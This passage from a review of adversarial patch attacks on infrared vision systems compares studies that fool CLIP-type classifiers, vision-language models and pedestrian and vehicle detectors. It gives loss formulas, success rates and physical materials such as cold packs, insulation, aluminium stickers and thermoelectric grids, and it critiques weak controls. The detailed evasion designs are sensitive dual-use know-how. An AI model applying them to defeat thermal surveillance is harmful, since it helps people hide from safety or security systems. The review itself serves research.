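| Plain or random patch, not optimised | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The position matters much less than the pattern. The adapted attacks use blocks, curves or grids originally designed to hide pedestrians from detectors. They did badly here partly because they searched without gradients and made only 300 to 1,100 trials per image, so the table doesn't show that their shapes are inherently weak.

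The four classifiers may also have been easy to fool. Before the attack, they labelled only 44% to 60% of the 300 images correctly, and they may often have chosen the correct label by only a small margin.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attempted a similar attack without gradients in *QR-Structured Thermal Triggers for Targeted Semantic Attacks on Infrared Vision-Language Models*. Each cell of their faint QR-like pattern darkens the image, brightens it or leaves it unchanged. The pattern made four CLIP-type classifiers choose "dog", "car" or "bicycle" in 34.3% of attempts on average, compared with 13.9% for the best adapted attack. The low contrast makes this task harder than InfraPatch's, so the lack of gradients explains only part of the gap between the two studies' results.

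### Causing any error

In InfraQR and UCGP, any wrong answer counts as a success. InfraQR computes a separate 37-by-37-pixel patch for each 224-by-224-pixel image, covering 2.7% of its area, and places it at the edge. It chooses the position by trying a plain grey square at 16 places around the border and picking the one that most reduces the image's similarity to the correct label. It then runs up to 1,000 gradient steps to make another label score higher than the correct one. The researchers checked the 300 test images by hand.

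UCGP uses one pattern for every image and pastes it onto a person, with sides a quarter of the person's height. Its loss ignores labels and rewards moving the image's vector away from the vectors of ordinary pictures of people:

r = ‖ (I − UUᵀ)(z′ − μ) ‖²

Here z′ is the vector of the attacked image, μ is the average vector of clean images of people, and the columns of U are the main directions in which those clean vectors vary. The formula counts only movement outside these directions. If people's vectors vary mainly from left to right, a shift of 3 to the right adds nothing to r, while a shift of 2 up adds 4. Without this term, the attack's success rate on OpenAI's CLIP fell from 94.3% to 35.0%. A second term breaks up the pattern of which images have similar vectors, and a third limits the patch's area and contrast.

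The search also averages over simulated camera changes and random warps that imitate folding cloth. The main test used 300 pictures of people from Infrared-COCO, another set of infrared-style images that a program made from colour photographs. An attack succeeds if the classifier chooses any of the 79 labels other than "person". In the table, the InfraQR columns give the percentage accuracy after an attack, and the UCGP columns give the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

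| Classifier | Clean accuracy, InfraQR's images | After best adapted attack | After InfraQR | Best adapted attack, UCGP's images | UCGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 98.7 | 86.9 | 0.7 | 22.7 | 94.3 |
| OpenCLIP | 96.0 | 80.4 | 3.6 | 34.0 | 61.7 |
| MetaCLIP | 96.7 | 91.2 | 10.8 | 20.7 | 34.3 |
| EVA-CLIP | 98.3 | 96.0 | 62.4 | 27.7 | 48.0 |

The results vary widely between classifiers, so testing only OpenAI's CLIP would overstate how well both attacks work. New UCGP patterns for other categories succeeded 98.7% of the time on dogs, but 61.0% on cars and 56.0% on bicycles. The rates may be lower for cars and bicycles because a small patch leaves more of a long or rigid object in view.

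The patches reduced the accuracy of captions and answers less than that of labels. Both studies used a language model as the judge. UCGP lowered the accuracy score of captions from 63–73 out of 100 to 44–53, and the share of correct answers by 16 to 23 percentage points. InfraQR, which computed the patch for this task using the question and its correct answer, lowered the share of correct answers by 11 to 17 points on 236 test questions.

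InfraQR's caption results are harder to interpret because the judge compared each caption with the one the same model wrote for the clean image. HCB, an adapted block pattern, lowered OpenAI CLIP's accuracy by only 1.7 points, but it lowered the consistency of LLaVA-1.6's captions by 29.7 points out of 100, almost as much as InfraQR did (33.0). Much of the change in these captions may therefore occur with any visible patch.

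### Transfer to unseen models

Both studies computed these patches without using the captioning and question-answering models, but they tested each model with a patch computed on the kind of CLIP encoder it relies on. LLaVA, for example, received patches computed on OpenAI's CLIP. The results show that errors spread from an encoder to the language model behind it, but they are weaker evidence about how the patches affect models with a different encoder.

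In the UCGP study, researchers computed five patterns on OpenAI's CLIP, each from a different dataset, and tested them on the other three classifiers, which use different encoders. Each pattern's average success rate on those three was between 8% and 35%. The paper's averages are higher, at 31% to 51%, because they include results on OpenAI's CLIP itself. Patterns computed on MetaCLIP did worse, with success rates of 2% to 12% on the other classifiers.

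The Infrared-COCO pattern that the search found for OpenAI's CLIP succeeded 51.2% of the time when transferred to MetaCLIP, compared with 34.3% for the one it found for MetaCLIP itself. The search evidently missed better patterns for MetaCLIP, so the model is less robust than its score in the main test suggests.

Patterns transferred between datasets much better against OpenAI's CLIP than against OpenCLIP. Against CLIP, the Infrared-COCO pattern succeeded on 93% to 100% of images from four datasets recorded with real thermal cameras. The same kind of transfer succeeded only 15% to 26% of the time against OpenCLIP. InfraPatch did not test transfer at all.

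### Covering the object or fooling the model

Any patch can cause errors by hiding part of the image. Suppose a classifier misses 5 people out of 100 without a patch, 25 when a plain grey square covers part of each person, and 60 with an optimised patch of the same size in the same place. The optimised patch caused 55 extra errors, but only 35 depend on its pattern. Without the grey square for comparison, a researcher would attribute all 55 to the pattern.

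InfraPatch tested plain grey patches and random patches of the same size as a control, and none produced the target answer, "giraffe". This is strong evidence that the pattern matters. It doesn't show how often a grey patch changed the answer to something else, because only "giraffe" counted as success.

InfraQR used a grey square to choose the patch's position but did not report how many errors the square caused. Li and colleagues argue that a patch at the image's edge exposes a weakness separate from hiding the object. But the search favours positions where a grey square does the most harm, and the object may reach the edge there. The adapted attacks used the same positions and left accuracy above 80% on every classifier, so hiding the object probably does not explain a fall in accuracy to 0.7%. However, their blocks and lines may cover less of the square than a plain patch would.

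UCGP doesn't test a plain patch either. The nearest equivalent, a random layout of lines, succeeded only 2% to 5% of the time, and a version with straight lines succeeded 4% to 7% of the time. The curved pattern therefore seems to matter a great deal, but the paper doesn't report how much of the person each version covers, and a difference in area could explain some of the gap.

A control patch can completely change the conclusion, as it does for one model in *Adversarial Patch Generation for Visual-Infrared Dense Prediction Tasks via Joint Position-Color Optimization* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). The attack, AP-PCO, targets models that use a visible and an infrared image together to count crowds, label every pixel or merge the two images. It pastes a circle at the same place in both images. Differential evolution chooses the circle's position and up to ten colours for each image pair.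 The infrared circle uses grey versions of the same colours, with reduced contrast.

The researchers tested 100 image pairs per task. Their control was a randomly coloured patch in a random position, presumably the same size as the adversarial patch. The table gives the average error in the number of people for crowd counting and mIoU out of 100 for segmentation.

| Task and model | No patch | Random patch | AP-PCO |
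|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, BL+IADM | 13.70 | 14.20 | 40.55 |
| Counting, CAGNet | 11.15 | 11.41 | 21.05 |
| Counting, CFAFNet | 11.15 | 11.11 | 59.19 |
| Segmentation, Openress | 24.41 | 6.99 | 6.69 |
| Segmentation, FEANet | 52.52 | 50.32 | 1.58 |
| Segmentation, SGFNet | 53.40 | 52.58 | 39.62 |

For Openress, the random patch did 98% as much damage as the optimised one, so optimisation added almost nothing. Patching only the visible image or only the infrared image also lowered its score to about 7. The random patch barely affected FEANet's segmentation, but the optimised patch destroyed it. Neither patch had much effect on image merging.

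The control in the counting experiments doesn't match the attack closely enough to rule out that the optimised circles work simply by hiding people. These circles tend to end up on the densest part of the crowd, where they cover many people, while a random circle may land on empty ground. Judging by the paper's image-quality scores, the optimised circle also changed the infrared images for BL+IADM about twice as much as the random one, measured by mean squared difference. A plain circle at the optimised position, with the same contrast, would be a better control.

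BL+IADM depended more on infrared in this test. Patching only the infrared image raised its counting error to 36.9, compared with 21.4 for patching only the visible image.

### What a software test leaves out

Software allows large samples, which make the results fairly precise. InfraPatch succeeded in 258 of 300 attempts on BLIP-2, giving a 95% confidence interval of 82% to 89% for its success rate. The researchers could also repeat the attack on the same images with patches of 3%, 5% and 7% of the area, and the success rates were 77%, 86% and 90%, respectively.

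But InfraQR's pattern would be very hard to make from real materials. Its cells are less than two pixels wide, and a black cell can be next to a white one. If the image's grey levels span 10 to 40 °C, the black cell has to look like a surface at 10 °C right beside one at 40 °C, but heat would spread between them. A real patch would also have to move with the camera to stay at the edge of every frame.

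Software also generated the backgrounds in the InfraPatch images and Infrared-COCO, so their grey levels are only estimates of what a thermal camera would have recorded. Studies that compute a pattern in software and then film it on pedestrians avoid these problems. AP-PCO shows only example photographs of its patches in a laboratory corridor and reports no success rate for them.

The UCGP researchers built a physical version of their pattern from cold packs that stay at 24 °C. They attached it to a person's inner garment, covered it with an outer one, and filmed the person with one infrared camera. The attack succeeded in 70.8% of frames indoors, at 6.2 to 11.0 metres, and in 74.0% outdoors, at 7.8 to 12.6 metres. The same pattern had succeeded on 94.3% of the stored images.

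Hu and colleagues sampled three frames a second from videos of 80 to 90 seconds, which gives about 250 frames per scene. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the 250 or so frames provide much less evidence than 250 separate trials would. The experiment also had no plain cold patch for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the curved pattern and how much from a cold area on the person's chest.

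## Physical patches tested against infrared cameras

Several research groups have used light bulbs, insulation, cold packs and aluminium to hide people and cars from infrared detectors in tests with real cameras. Their success rates often exceed 90%. However, most of the trials were small and used detectors from 2020 or earlier, and in one trial, one extra metre of distance cut the success rate by more than half. The tests of car stickers provide the strongest evidence, because the researchers also filmed the same cars with randomly shaped stickers and with none.

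Most of the trials changed a surface's temperature by adding heat, blocking heat, or attaching something warm or cold. The car stickers instead changed the surface's emissivity.

### Added heat

The bulb board that Zhu and colleagues tested in 2021 heats small areas in front of a person. In a thermal image, a lit bulb is a bright spot that fades smoothly towards its edge. The researchers measured the temperature across one bulb and fitted a Gaussian curve:

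temperature rise = A · exp( −r² / 2σ² )

Here r is the distance from the bulb's centre, A is the rise at the centre, and σ sets the width of the spot. The measurements fixed A and σ, so the program only had to choose positions for the 22 spots.

Several people then walked the same path three times, once with the board, once with a blank board of the same size, and once with no board. A camera with a resolution of 384 by 288 pixels filmed them from 3 to 15 metres away and from up to 45 degrees to either side. Half of the 20 videos were indoors, and each condition provided 1,853 frames.

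On camera, the bulb board reduced YOLOv3's average precision by 34.5% and the blank board reduced it by 14.9%, so more than two fifths of the loss would have occurred without any bulbs. In software, the reductions were 64.1% and 29.7%. The bulb pattern therefore accounted for about 34 percentage points of the reduction in software and about 20 on camera.

Zhu and colleagues computed a second pattern on three detectors at once, hoping it would also work on others. On camera, it reduced average precision by 21.7% for Cascade R-CNN and 25.2% for RetinaNet, neither of which they had used to compute it. They did not report how a blank board affected either detector, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from the pattern.

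### Blocked heat

Insulation makes part of a warm object look cooler by slowing the flow of heat to its outer surface. In a simple heat balance, the temperature of that surface is

T_surface = T_air + (T_body − T_air) · R_air / (R_patch + R_air)

R_patch is the patch's resistance to heat flow, and R_air is the resistance between its surface and the surrounding air. Suppose the body is at 33 °C, the air is at 20 °C and R_patch is four times R_air. The patch's surface settles at 22.6 °C, about 10 degrees below the body. If the air is at 30 °C, the difference is only 2.4 degrees. The same patch therefore contrasts much less with the body on a hot day than in a cool room.

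Wei, Yu and Huang (2023), in *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, tested shaped pieces of insulation on a person. They gave the whole patch one grey value, taken from real thermal images of the material, and used a program to select which pixels to cover. A penalty encouraged the covered pixels to form connected pieces.

In the basic physical trial, the person stood indoors, facing a camera 4 metres away. The researchers then changed one condition at a time and filmed each for 20 seconds, or about 200 frames. The table shows how often YOLOv3 missed the person at a confidence threshold of 0.5.

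| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Facing the camera, 4 m, indoors | 94.7% |
| Turned 10° | 92.0% |
| Turned 20° | 89.1% |
| Turned 30° | 83.4% |
| Camera at 6 m | 77.3% |
| Sitting | 76.7% |
| Outdoors | 87.7% |

The paper reports no physical trial with a plain patch. In the software test, ordinary shapes in random positions never succeeded, which suggests that covering a small part of the person was not enough. But that test used stored street images, so it doesn't show how often the detector would have missed this person in these rooms.

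Wei and colleagues also attached insulation to a vehicle and filmed it from above. Rotated Cascade R-CNN, a detector that draws tilted boxes, missed the vehicle in 696 of 750 frames (92.8%). Zhu and colleagues describe this as a test on a model car, which has no engine and therefore a simpler heat pattern than a real car.

Earlier researchers had covered a full suit of clothing with insulation in a pattern like a QR code, so that it would work from any direction. Wei and colleagues compared their patch with published results for the suit. The patch did better from the front, and the two performed similarly at distances of 3 to 6 metres. The comparison favours the patch because it includes only angles within 30 degrees of the front. A patch on the chest is useless when the person turns round, but the suit also has the pattern on its back.

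### Hot and cold patches

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *HOTCOLD Block*, used wearable pastes that stay near 53 °C or 24 °C. Their paper is the source of the HCB pattern that did poorly against vision-language models in software. Each patch is a 3-by-3 grid, and a program chooses which cells are on and the patches' size and position.

The physical trial took place in a laboratory and used a phone-mounted camera with a resolution of only 160 by 120 pixels. YOLOv5 missed the person wearing the patches 95.7% of the time at 1 metre and 96.6% at 2 metres, but only 36.0% at 3 metres and 31.0% at 4 metres. The researchers suggest that the camera's low resolution distorted the patches' shapes at longer range. The trial used 112 images from eight videos, an average of 28 per distance.

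In software tests, optimising the patch design improved on random blocks when the patches were few and small, but added almost nothing once they covered enough of the person. With four patches, each 12% as wide as the person is tall, the optimised design succeeded 40.4% of the time, compared with 23.9% for random blocks that did not overlap. With seven patches of 16%, the rates were 89.9% and 88.4%.

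In *Adversarial Infrared Blocks*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2023) put similar hot and cold patches under a person's clothing, on the front, sides and back. Their program chose each patch's position, length and angle, and whether it was hot or cold. They filmed the person from 3.8 to 8.6 metres away, at seven angles from 0 to 180 degrees, with a 352 by 264 pixel camera.

At 3.8 metres, the attack on YOLOv3 succeeded every time at all seven angles. Results at longer distances were erratic. At 5.4 metres, for example, the success rate was 100% at 30 degrees, 45.8% at 60 degrees and 81.3% at 90 degrees. The average success rate over all 28 combinations of distance and angle was 87%. The trial had no random blocks for comparison, although in software tests random blocks had succeeded nearly as often as optimised ones (44.6% against 49.2%).

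### Cold shapes in software and on camera

Tiliwalidi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Infrared Geometry*, reduced the pattern to two lines, a triangle or an ellipse. Their attack, AdvIG, needs only the detector's confidence scores. It uses particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidate patterns moves through the possible shapes and positions. Each candidate is a list of numbers θ with a velocity v, and at every step the program updates both:

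v ← ωv + c₁r₁(own best − θ) + c₂r₂(group's best − θ)

θ ← θ + v

The first term keeps the candidate moving in its current direction. The other two pull it towards the best pattern it has found and the best that any candidate has found. The coefficients ω, c₁, c₂, r₁ and r₂ set the strength of each term.

In the physical trial, cold patches at 24 °C formed the shapes inside a person's clothing. The camera again had a resolution of 160 by 120 pixels and filmed from 2 to 6 metres away. The target was YOLOv3 with a confidence threshold of 0.5. The table gives success rates in percent.

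| Shape | Software | 2 m | 3 m | 4 m | 5 m | 6 m | Physical average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines | 93.1 | 37.2 | 44.3 | 59.7 | 97.7 | 66.7 | 61.1 |
| Triangle | 86.8 | 45.8 | 33.8 | 63.9 | 73.5 | 88.9 | 61.2 |
| Ellipse | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.3 | 91.7 | 91.2 | 96.2 |

The lines lost 32 percentage points between software and camera, the triangle lost 26, and the ellipse lost only 4. (One table gives 91.3% instead of 93.1% for the lines in software.) The change from pixels to real materials is only one possible reason for these losses. In software, the program searched for a new pattern for every image, and the attack counted as a success if any attempt worked. On camera, the person wore a fixed arrangement of patches that had to work from frame to frame. A fairer comparison would paste that arrangement into many stored images.

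The ellipse may have worked so well because of its size. In software, the search needed an average of 2.6 attempts to find a successful ellipse, compared with 72 for the lines and 113 for the triangle, so one of the first few random ellipses was usually good enough. The physical ellipse also used 12 cold patches, while the triangle used 10 and the lines used 8.

But area can't be the whole explanation, because adding other shapes to the ellipse weakened the attack. An ellipse with two lines averaged 59.7%, and an ellipse with a triangle averaged 46.6%. Either the outline matters a great deal or results vary widely between filming sessions. The paper doesn't give the number of people or frames and reports no repeated sessions, so there is no way to tell which.

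The lines and the triangle worked better at 5 and 6 metres than at 2 and 3. In the *HOTCOLD Block* trial, which used a camera of the same low resolution, the attack failed beyond 2 metres. Resolution alone therefore doesn't determine the range at which a patch works.

### Changed emissivity

Aluminium stickers change how much radiation a car emits and reflects without heating or cooling it. The emissivity is about 0.1 for the aluminium and 0.8 for the car's ordinary surface. Near room temperature, the difference in apparent temperature between the two is roughly

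contrast ≈ (0.8 − 0.1) × (T − T_surroundings)

A body panel 30 degrees warmer than the surroundings it reflects gives a contrast of 21 degrees, while one 2 degrees warmer gives only 1.4 degrees. The stickers should therefore stand out most on a warm car under a cold sky, and least on a cold car in an underground car park.

Zhu and colleagues built a three-dimensional model of a Mercedes-Benz A200L from thermal photographs taken with the engine running. They optimised the outlines and positions of five stickers to work from every direction, using expectation over transformation to allow for errors in cutting and placing the stickers and for changes in temperature.

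For the physical trial, they used two cars of this model, one black and one white, in surface and underground car parks. They tested the same car with the optimised stickers, with randomly shaped stickers and with no stickers. The 30 videos yielded 3,688 images from various distances and angles. The table shows how often Faster R-CNN missed the car at a confidence threshold of 0.6.

| Test | No stickers | Random stickers | Optimised stickers |
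|---|---|---|---|
| Computer renderings | 2.10% | 18.26% | 96.31% |
| Small model cars | 19.08% | 35.37% | 84.86% |
| Real cars, engine running | 0.66% | 6.21% | 91.49% |
| Real cars, engine off for an hour | 1.86% | 5.72% | 88.42% |

On the real cars with the engine running, the detector's miss rate was 85 percentage points higher with the optimised stickers than with the random ones. The detector almost always found the unaltered cars, so the footage alone doesn't explain the misses. The comparisons mattered even more for the small model cars, because the detector missed one in five of them without stickers.

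The results with the engine off suggest that the stickers don't depend on engine heat. However, the trial took place on a sunny day at about 25 °C, and the paper combines the results from the two kinds of car park. A cold car underground is the hardest case according to the contrast formula, and the success rate there could be much lower than the combined rate.

The physical trial also covered fewer viewing angles than the computer model. The renderings included views from directly above, but the real camera stood only 1 to 2 metres off the ground. From 3 metres away, a camera 2 metres high points down at the middle of a car at about 23 degrees. The real-car result is therefore most relevant to cameras at roughly the height of other vehicles and provides little evidence about drones.

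Zhu and colleagues tested six other detectors only on the renderings, where the optimised stickers succeeded between 73.35% and 95.80% of the time. Random stickers also worked often against some of these detectors. YOLOv3, for example, missed half of the cars with random stickers and 86.52% of those with optimised ones. Optimising the stickers therefore raised the success rate by 37 percentage points against YOLOv3, compared with 78 against Faster R-CNN.

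The insulating-patch method, adapted to the rendered car, succeeded only 14.97% of the time against Faster R-CNN, less often than random stickers. It was designed to produce a new pattern for each image, so it was poorly suited to a test that required one pattern for all directions. AdvDyn, a newer attack from October 2026, also changes emissivity.

### Controlled temperature

Insulation and pastes have a fixed pattern once they are in place. In *AdvDisplay*, Li, Wan and colleagues avoid this limit with a grid of thermoelectric coolers, which heat or cool a surface depending on the direction of the electric current. Sensors measure each cell's temperature and a controller corrects it, so the grid works like a coarse thermal screen.

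Each cell is 4 centimetres across, and heat leaks between neighbours. The program therefore adds a penalty for temperature differences between adjacent cells:

penalty = Σ √( (Tᵢ,ⱼ − Tᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (Tᵢ,ⱼ − Tᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² )

Tᵢ,ⱼ is the temperature of the cell in row i and column j. In a single row of four cells, temperatures of 20, 40, 20 and 40 °C give a penalty of 60, while 20, 20, 40 and 40 °C give 20. The optimisation therefore favours large areas of similar temperature over fine detail. A second penalty limits power use by keeping cells close to air temperature.

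Li and colleagues report that their device was more effective than earlier methods. Testers could also show a blank, random or optimised pattern on the same device without moving it, so any difference between the videos would depend on the pattern and not on the device's size, weight or position.

### Why shape and position matter more than fine texture

A physical attacker usually has only one or two grey levels to work with. Pieces of insulation and aluminium stickers each look nearly uniform in a thermal image. Warming and cooling pastes appear at about 0.9 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The attacker can therefore mainly vary the patch's outline, size and position.

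Heat conduction and the camera's limited resolution remove much of a patch's fine detail. If a camera 160 pixels wide covers a scene 4 metres across, each pixel covers 2.5 centimetres. A checkerboard of 1-centimetre hot and cold squares would blur to a nearly uniform grey, even if no heat flowed between the squares. A dark shape 20 centimetres wide would still span eight pixels.

Wei and colleagues measured the effects of patch shape and position separately in software. Attacks succeeded 93.6% of the time when both were optimised, but 59.7% of the time with optimised shapes in random positions and 54.2% with ordinary shapes, such as squares and triangles, in optimised positions.

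Detectors do respond to fine texture when an attacker can produce it. Without the penalties that force pixels to be black or white and to group together, the insulating-patch attack looked like a QR code and succeeded on every stored image. In the bulb study, the pixel-by-pixel patch reduced average precision by 74.6%, compared with 64.1% for the smooth spots. In the InfraPatch software tests, the pattern mattered far more than the position. Shape matters more in physical attacks because it survives manufacture and filming, even though freely chosen pixels would fool the detector more often.

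The patch also has to differ in brightness from what is behind it. When Tiliwalidi and colleagues varied the grey level of their lines in software, the attack succeeded 93.1% of the time with black lines, 46.7% with a light grey similar to the pedestrians, and 75.0% with white. A patch with a well-designed shape can therefore lose much of its effect if the weather brings its apparent temperature closer to that of the clothing.

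The best shape also depends on the object being detected. In software tests against six pedestrian detectors, the ellipse had the highest average success rate, at 92.5%. Against six vehicle detectors, it had the lowest, at 50.4%, while the triangle reached 82.2%.

### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

The trials differ in almost every respect that affects the success rate. The table covers the six with detailed physical measurements.

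| Trial | Main detector | Confidence threshold | Distance | Plain or random patch on camera | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulb board | YOLOv3 | none (average precision) | 3–15 m | yes | average precision down 34.5% |
| Insulating patch | YOLOv3 | 0.5 | 4–6 m | no | 76.7–94.7% |
| HOTCOLD Block | YOLOv5 | not given | 1–4 m | no | 31.0–96.6% |
| Infrared blocks | YOLOv3 | not given | 3.8–8.6 m | no | 40.8–100% |
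| AdvIG, single shapes | YOLOv3 | 0.5 | 2–6 m | no | 33.8–100% |
| Car stickers | Faster R-CNN | 0.6 | various | yes | 91.5% |

The confidence threshold alone can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Suppose a detector gives a disguised person scores of 0.45, 0.55, 0.58, 0.65 and 0.72 in five frames, and the attack counts as successful when the score falls below the threshold. The success rate is 20% with a threshold of 0.5, 60% with 0.6 and 80% with 0.7.

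Hu and colleagues report that at 8.6 metres and 120 degrees, their attack had a success rate of 86.4%, yet the detector's average precision was 100%. This may be because the detector still drew correct boxes but gave them low confidence. Average precision takes account of low-confidence boxes, while a success rate usually ignores those below the threshold. If so, an operator could have found most of these people again by lowering the threshold, though this might have caused more false alarms elsewhere.

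Definitions of success also differ. The car-sticker rate includes cars that the detector would have missed anyway, whereas the AdvIG, HOTCOLD and infrared-block papers count only people whom the detector found before the attack. Excluding targets the detector had already missed is simple in software, where the same image exists with and without the patch. Researchers who film a physical patch need a separate video without it, so their results depend on how closely the two videos match.

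An attack's average success rate also depends on which distances the researchers include. HOTCOLD's average is 64.8% over all four distances, but it would be 96% if the trial had stopped at 2 metres and about 34% if it had started at 3 metres. Hu and colleagues list the same 64.8% for HOTCOLD beside 93.0% for their own attack, so they appear to have copied the HOTCOLD figure from the original paper. The two figures come from different detectors, cameras and distances. When Tiliwalidi and colleagues reproduced HOTCOLD with their own equipment, its physical success rate was 51.6%.

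The same caution applies to UPPA, a 2026 attack with a reported physical success rate of 92.59% and transfer across five datasets and nine detectors. Its physical rate is 1.1 percentage points above that of the car stickers, but the trials used different targets and procedures, so such a small gap isn't evidence that UPPA is more effective. The transfer across datasets was measured on stored images, which can't establish whether the physical patch would fool all nine detectors through a camera.

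### Old detectors and small training sets

None of the six trials in the table included a camera test of a detector designed after 2020. Faster R-CNN dates from 2015, YOLOv3 from 2018, and YOLOv5 and DETR from 2020. The closest evidence on a newer design is the software test of the insulating-patch attack on YOLO-v8, in which the attack still succeeded about two thirds of the time against a detector trained with KGAT.

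It is unclear whether newer detector designs would resist these attacks better. DETR was the first widely used detector based on a transformer, the architecture behind many current vision models. In software tests, HOTCOLD, AdvIG and the infrared blocks were all less effective against DETR than against any other pedestrian detector tested. HOTCOLD succeeded 4.5% of the time against DETR, compared with 40.4% against YOLOv5. But the car stickers succeeded 83.83% of the time in renderings against Deformable DETR, a later version of the same design.

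Tiliwalidi and colleagues also ran other detectors on the physical frames that had fooled YOLOv3. DETR missed the person in 37.9% of the ellipse frames at 2 metres and in none at 5 or 6 metres. RetinaNet missed the person in 61.5% of the frames at 6 metres but in none at 3 or 4 metres. An attack that succeeds against one detector can thus fail completely against another on the same frame. Hu and colleagues found much better transfer from YOLOv3 to Faster R-CNN, with a 100% success rate at 3.8 metres from six of the seven angles.

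The training data may also have made some targets easier to fool. The bulb, infrared-block and AdvIG studies each fine-tuned YOLOv3 on only 710 images from the FLIR dataset of street scenes, then ran physical tests with a different camera from the one used for the dataset. The dataset's camera had 640 by 512 pixels, about 17 times as many as the phone cameras in two of the trials. A detector may miss people more often in unfamiliar footage even without a patch. The bulb trial allowed for this by filming the same people with nothing in their hands, but the AdvIG and infrared-block papers do not report how often the detector missed people without patches in their physical tests.

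## Physical attacks that span visible and infrared bands

One set of clothes can hide a person from both a colour camera and a thermal camera. In the most thorough trial, detectors that combine visible and infrared images missed people in specially patterned clothing in 74% to 79% of frames, compared with 15% to 22% for people in randomly patterned clothing. Adding a second sensor makes a physical attack harder to design, but it protects much less against an attacker who targets both sensors.

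### Reaching two cameras with one object

An attacker who wants to fool both visible and thermal cameras has to control a surface's colour and its thermal radiation together. Ordinary print rarely shows up in a thermal image, and a cold pack under a shirt doesn't change the shirt's colour. Changing a surface's colour or thermal radiation also often affects the other. Aluminium, for example, makes part of a shirt look cold to a thermal camera but also makes that part look silver in visible light.

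One early solution put a printed patch and a metal patch side by side. Kim, Yu and Ro criticize this approach in *Multispectral Invisible Coating* (2023) because it doubles the size of the patch. Later designs use a single object.

The simplest of these attacks relies on shape. The unified adversarial patch (2023) is a piece of material that differs from its background in both colour and apparent temperature, so visible and infrared cameras record the same outline. A program searches for an outline that misleads both a visible and a thermal detector. TOUAP (2025) also relies mainly on shape. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *CDUPatch* that these methods fit the outline to a single pair of images, and they show a shape that hides one vehicle but fails on another.

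Kim and colleagues instead covered a printed pattern with transparent window film, which lets through about 70% of visible light but has a low emissivity. They used two films, with emissivities of 0.4 and 0.06. As with the aluminium car stickers, the contrast depends on the surroundings. If the clothing is at 30 °C and the surroundings are at 20 °C, bare fabric with an emissivity of 0.9 looks like 29 °C, and the two films look like 24 °C and 20.6 °C. This gives the attacker three thermal grey levels. The film also dims the print, because light passes through it twice, on its way to the print and back, and only about half (0.7 × 0.7) returns to the camera.

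CDUPatch needs only a printed board, because dark colours absorb more sunlight and become hotter. Long and colleagues describe the effect with a heat balance:

T_surface = ( αG / (εσ) + T_air⁴ )^¼

Here α is the share of sunlight the colour absorbs, G is the sunlight's power per square metre, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. With 800 watts of sunlight per square metre, air at 25 °C and an emissivity of 0.9, a black area (α = 0.9) would reach 112 °C and a white one (α = 0.2) would reach 51 °C. These temperatures are far too high because the formula leaves out the heat that moving air carries away, but the black area would still be hotter. At night G is zero, so every colour settles at the air temperature and the thermal pattern disappears.

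Long and colleagues used a small network instead of this formula to design the patch. They took visible and infrared photographs of boards printed with colour gradients and trained the network to predict each colour's infrared grey level. Its predictions reflect the sunlight, wind and air temperature at the time, so they may be wrong in other weather.

*MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) combines materials with different emissivities, such as metals and ceramics, in a dartboard-like pattern. An evolutionary search sets the material for each cell and the patch's shape and position. Many of the materials come in several colours, so the attacker can choose colour and emissivity fairly independently.

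Huang and colleagues claim that the pattern keeps its contrast at any air temperature, but their model omits the radiation that surfaces reflect. It treats a surface's infrared brightness as proportional to ε·T⁴, so a cell with an emissivity of 0.9 is always six times as bright as one with 0.15. The full grey-body formula, which includes reflection, gives a ratio of only 1.23 for a patch at 300 K in surroundings at 280 K, and the contrast vanishes if the surroundings are also at 300 K. In the 280 K case, about 81% of the radiation from the low-emissivity cell is reflected, although the researchers argue that emission dominates when an object is warmer than its surroundings.

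Another design from 2025 uses fabric that reveals a visible pattern when it warms up, and the warmth also shows in the thermal image. Unlike the passive designs, it needs a heat source.

### Clothing with separate visible and thermal regions

Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, divide a garment into small areas, each of which is either printed fabric or aluminium film. Nothing covers the print, so it keeps its full brightness. They call the design NORP and describe each area as

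X = p · [print colour, body heat] + (1 − p) · [film colour, film brightness]

where p is 1 for fabric and 0 for film. The attacker can print any colour on the fabric, but the wearer's body determines how warm it looks. The film has a fixed appearance in both bands.

A gradient method needs p to change smoothly, but no real material is 60% fabric and 40% film. Suppose the fabric has a visible brightness of 1.0, the film has 0.5, and p is 0.6. The simulated mixture then has a brightness of 0.8, and the program adjusts the rest of the pattern to suit that value. When the program rounds p to 1, the brightness jumps to 1.0, which the rest of the pattern was not adjusted for.

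To avoid this, the program picks a new random 70% of the areas at each step, rounds each to the nearer material and adjusts only its colour. In the remaining 30%, it keeps the colours fixed and adjusts p. In software tests, this raised success rates from 46–88% to at least 98.8% for every detector.

Most earlier two-band patches worked only when viewed from roughly in front. To cover all viewing angles, Zhu and colleagues built matching visible and thermal 3D models of a person and their clothing, using real thermal photographs for the thermal surfaces. They rendered the clothed figure from all sides, pasted it into paired street images, and used expectation over transformation to allow for physical variation. The software test used 500 image pairs, with simulated distances of 2.5 to 20 metres.

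The attacks targeted three detectors that combine the visible and infrared bands at different stages. Prob-E merges the images (early fusion), Prob-M merges features from two branches (middle fusion), and Prob-L merges the predictions (late fusion). The attacks also targeted a separate pair of YOLOv11 detectors, one for each band.

For the physical trial, five volunteers appeared in groups of two to four. They wore the optimised clothing, clothing with a random pattern of print and film, or ordinary clothing, or held a unified adversarial patch. A phone and a thermal camera filmed them simultaneously, indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall, at 2 to 15 metres and from all directions. Sampling the 116 videos once a second yielded 5,220 pairs of visible and thermal images. The table shows the percentage of people each detector missed at a confidence threshold of 0.6.

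| Detector | Ordinary clothing | Random pattern | Unified patch | NORP | NORP in software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prob-E, early fusion | 15.2 | 15.6 | 33.4 | 73.5 | 100.0 |
| Prob-M, middle fusion | 19.6 | 21.5 | 33.3 | 76.5 | 100.0 |
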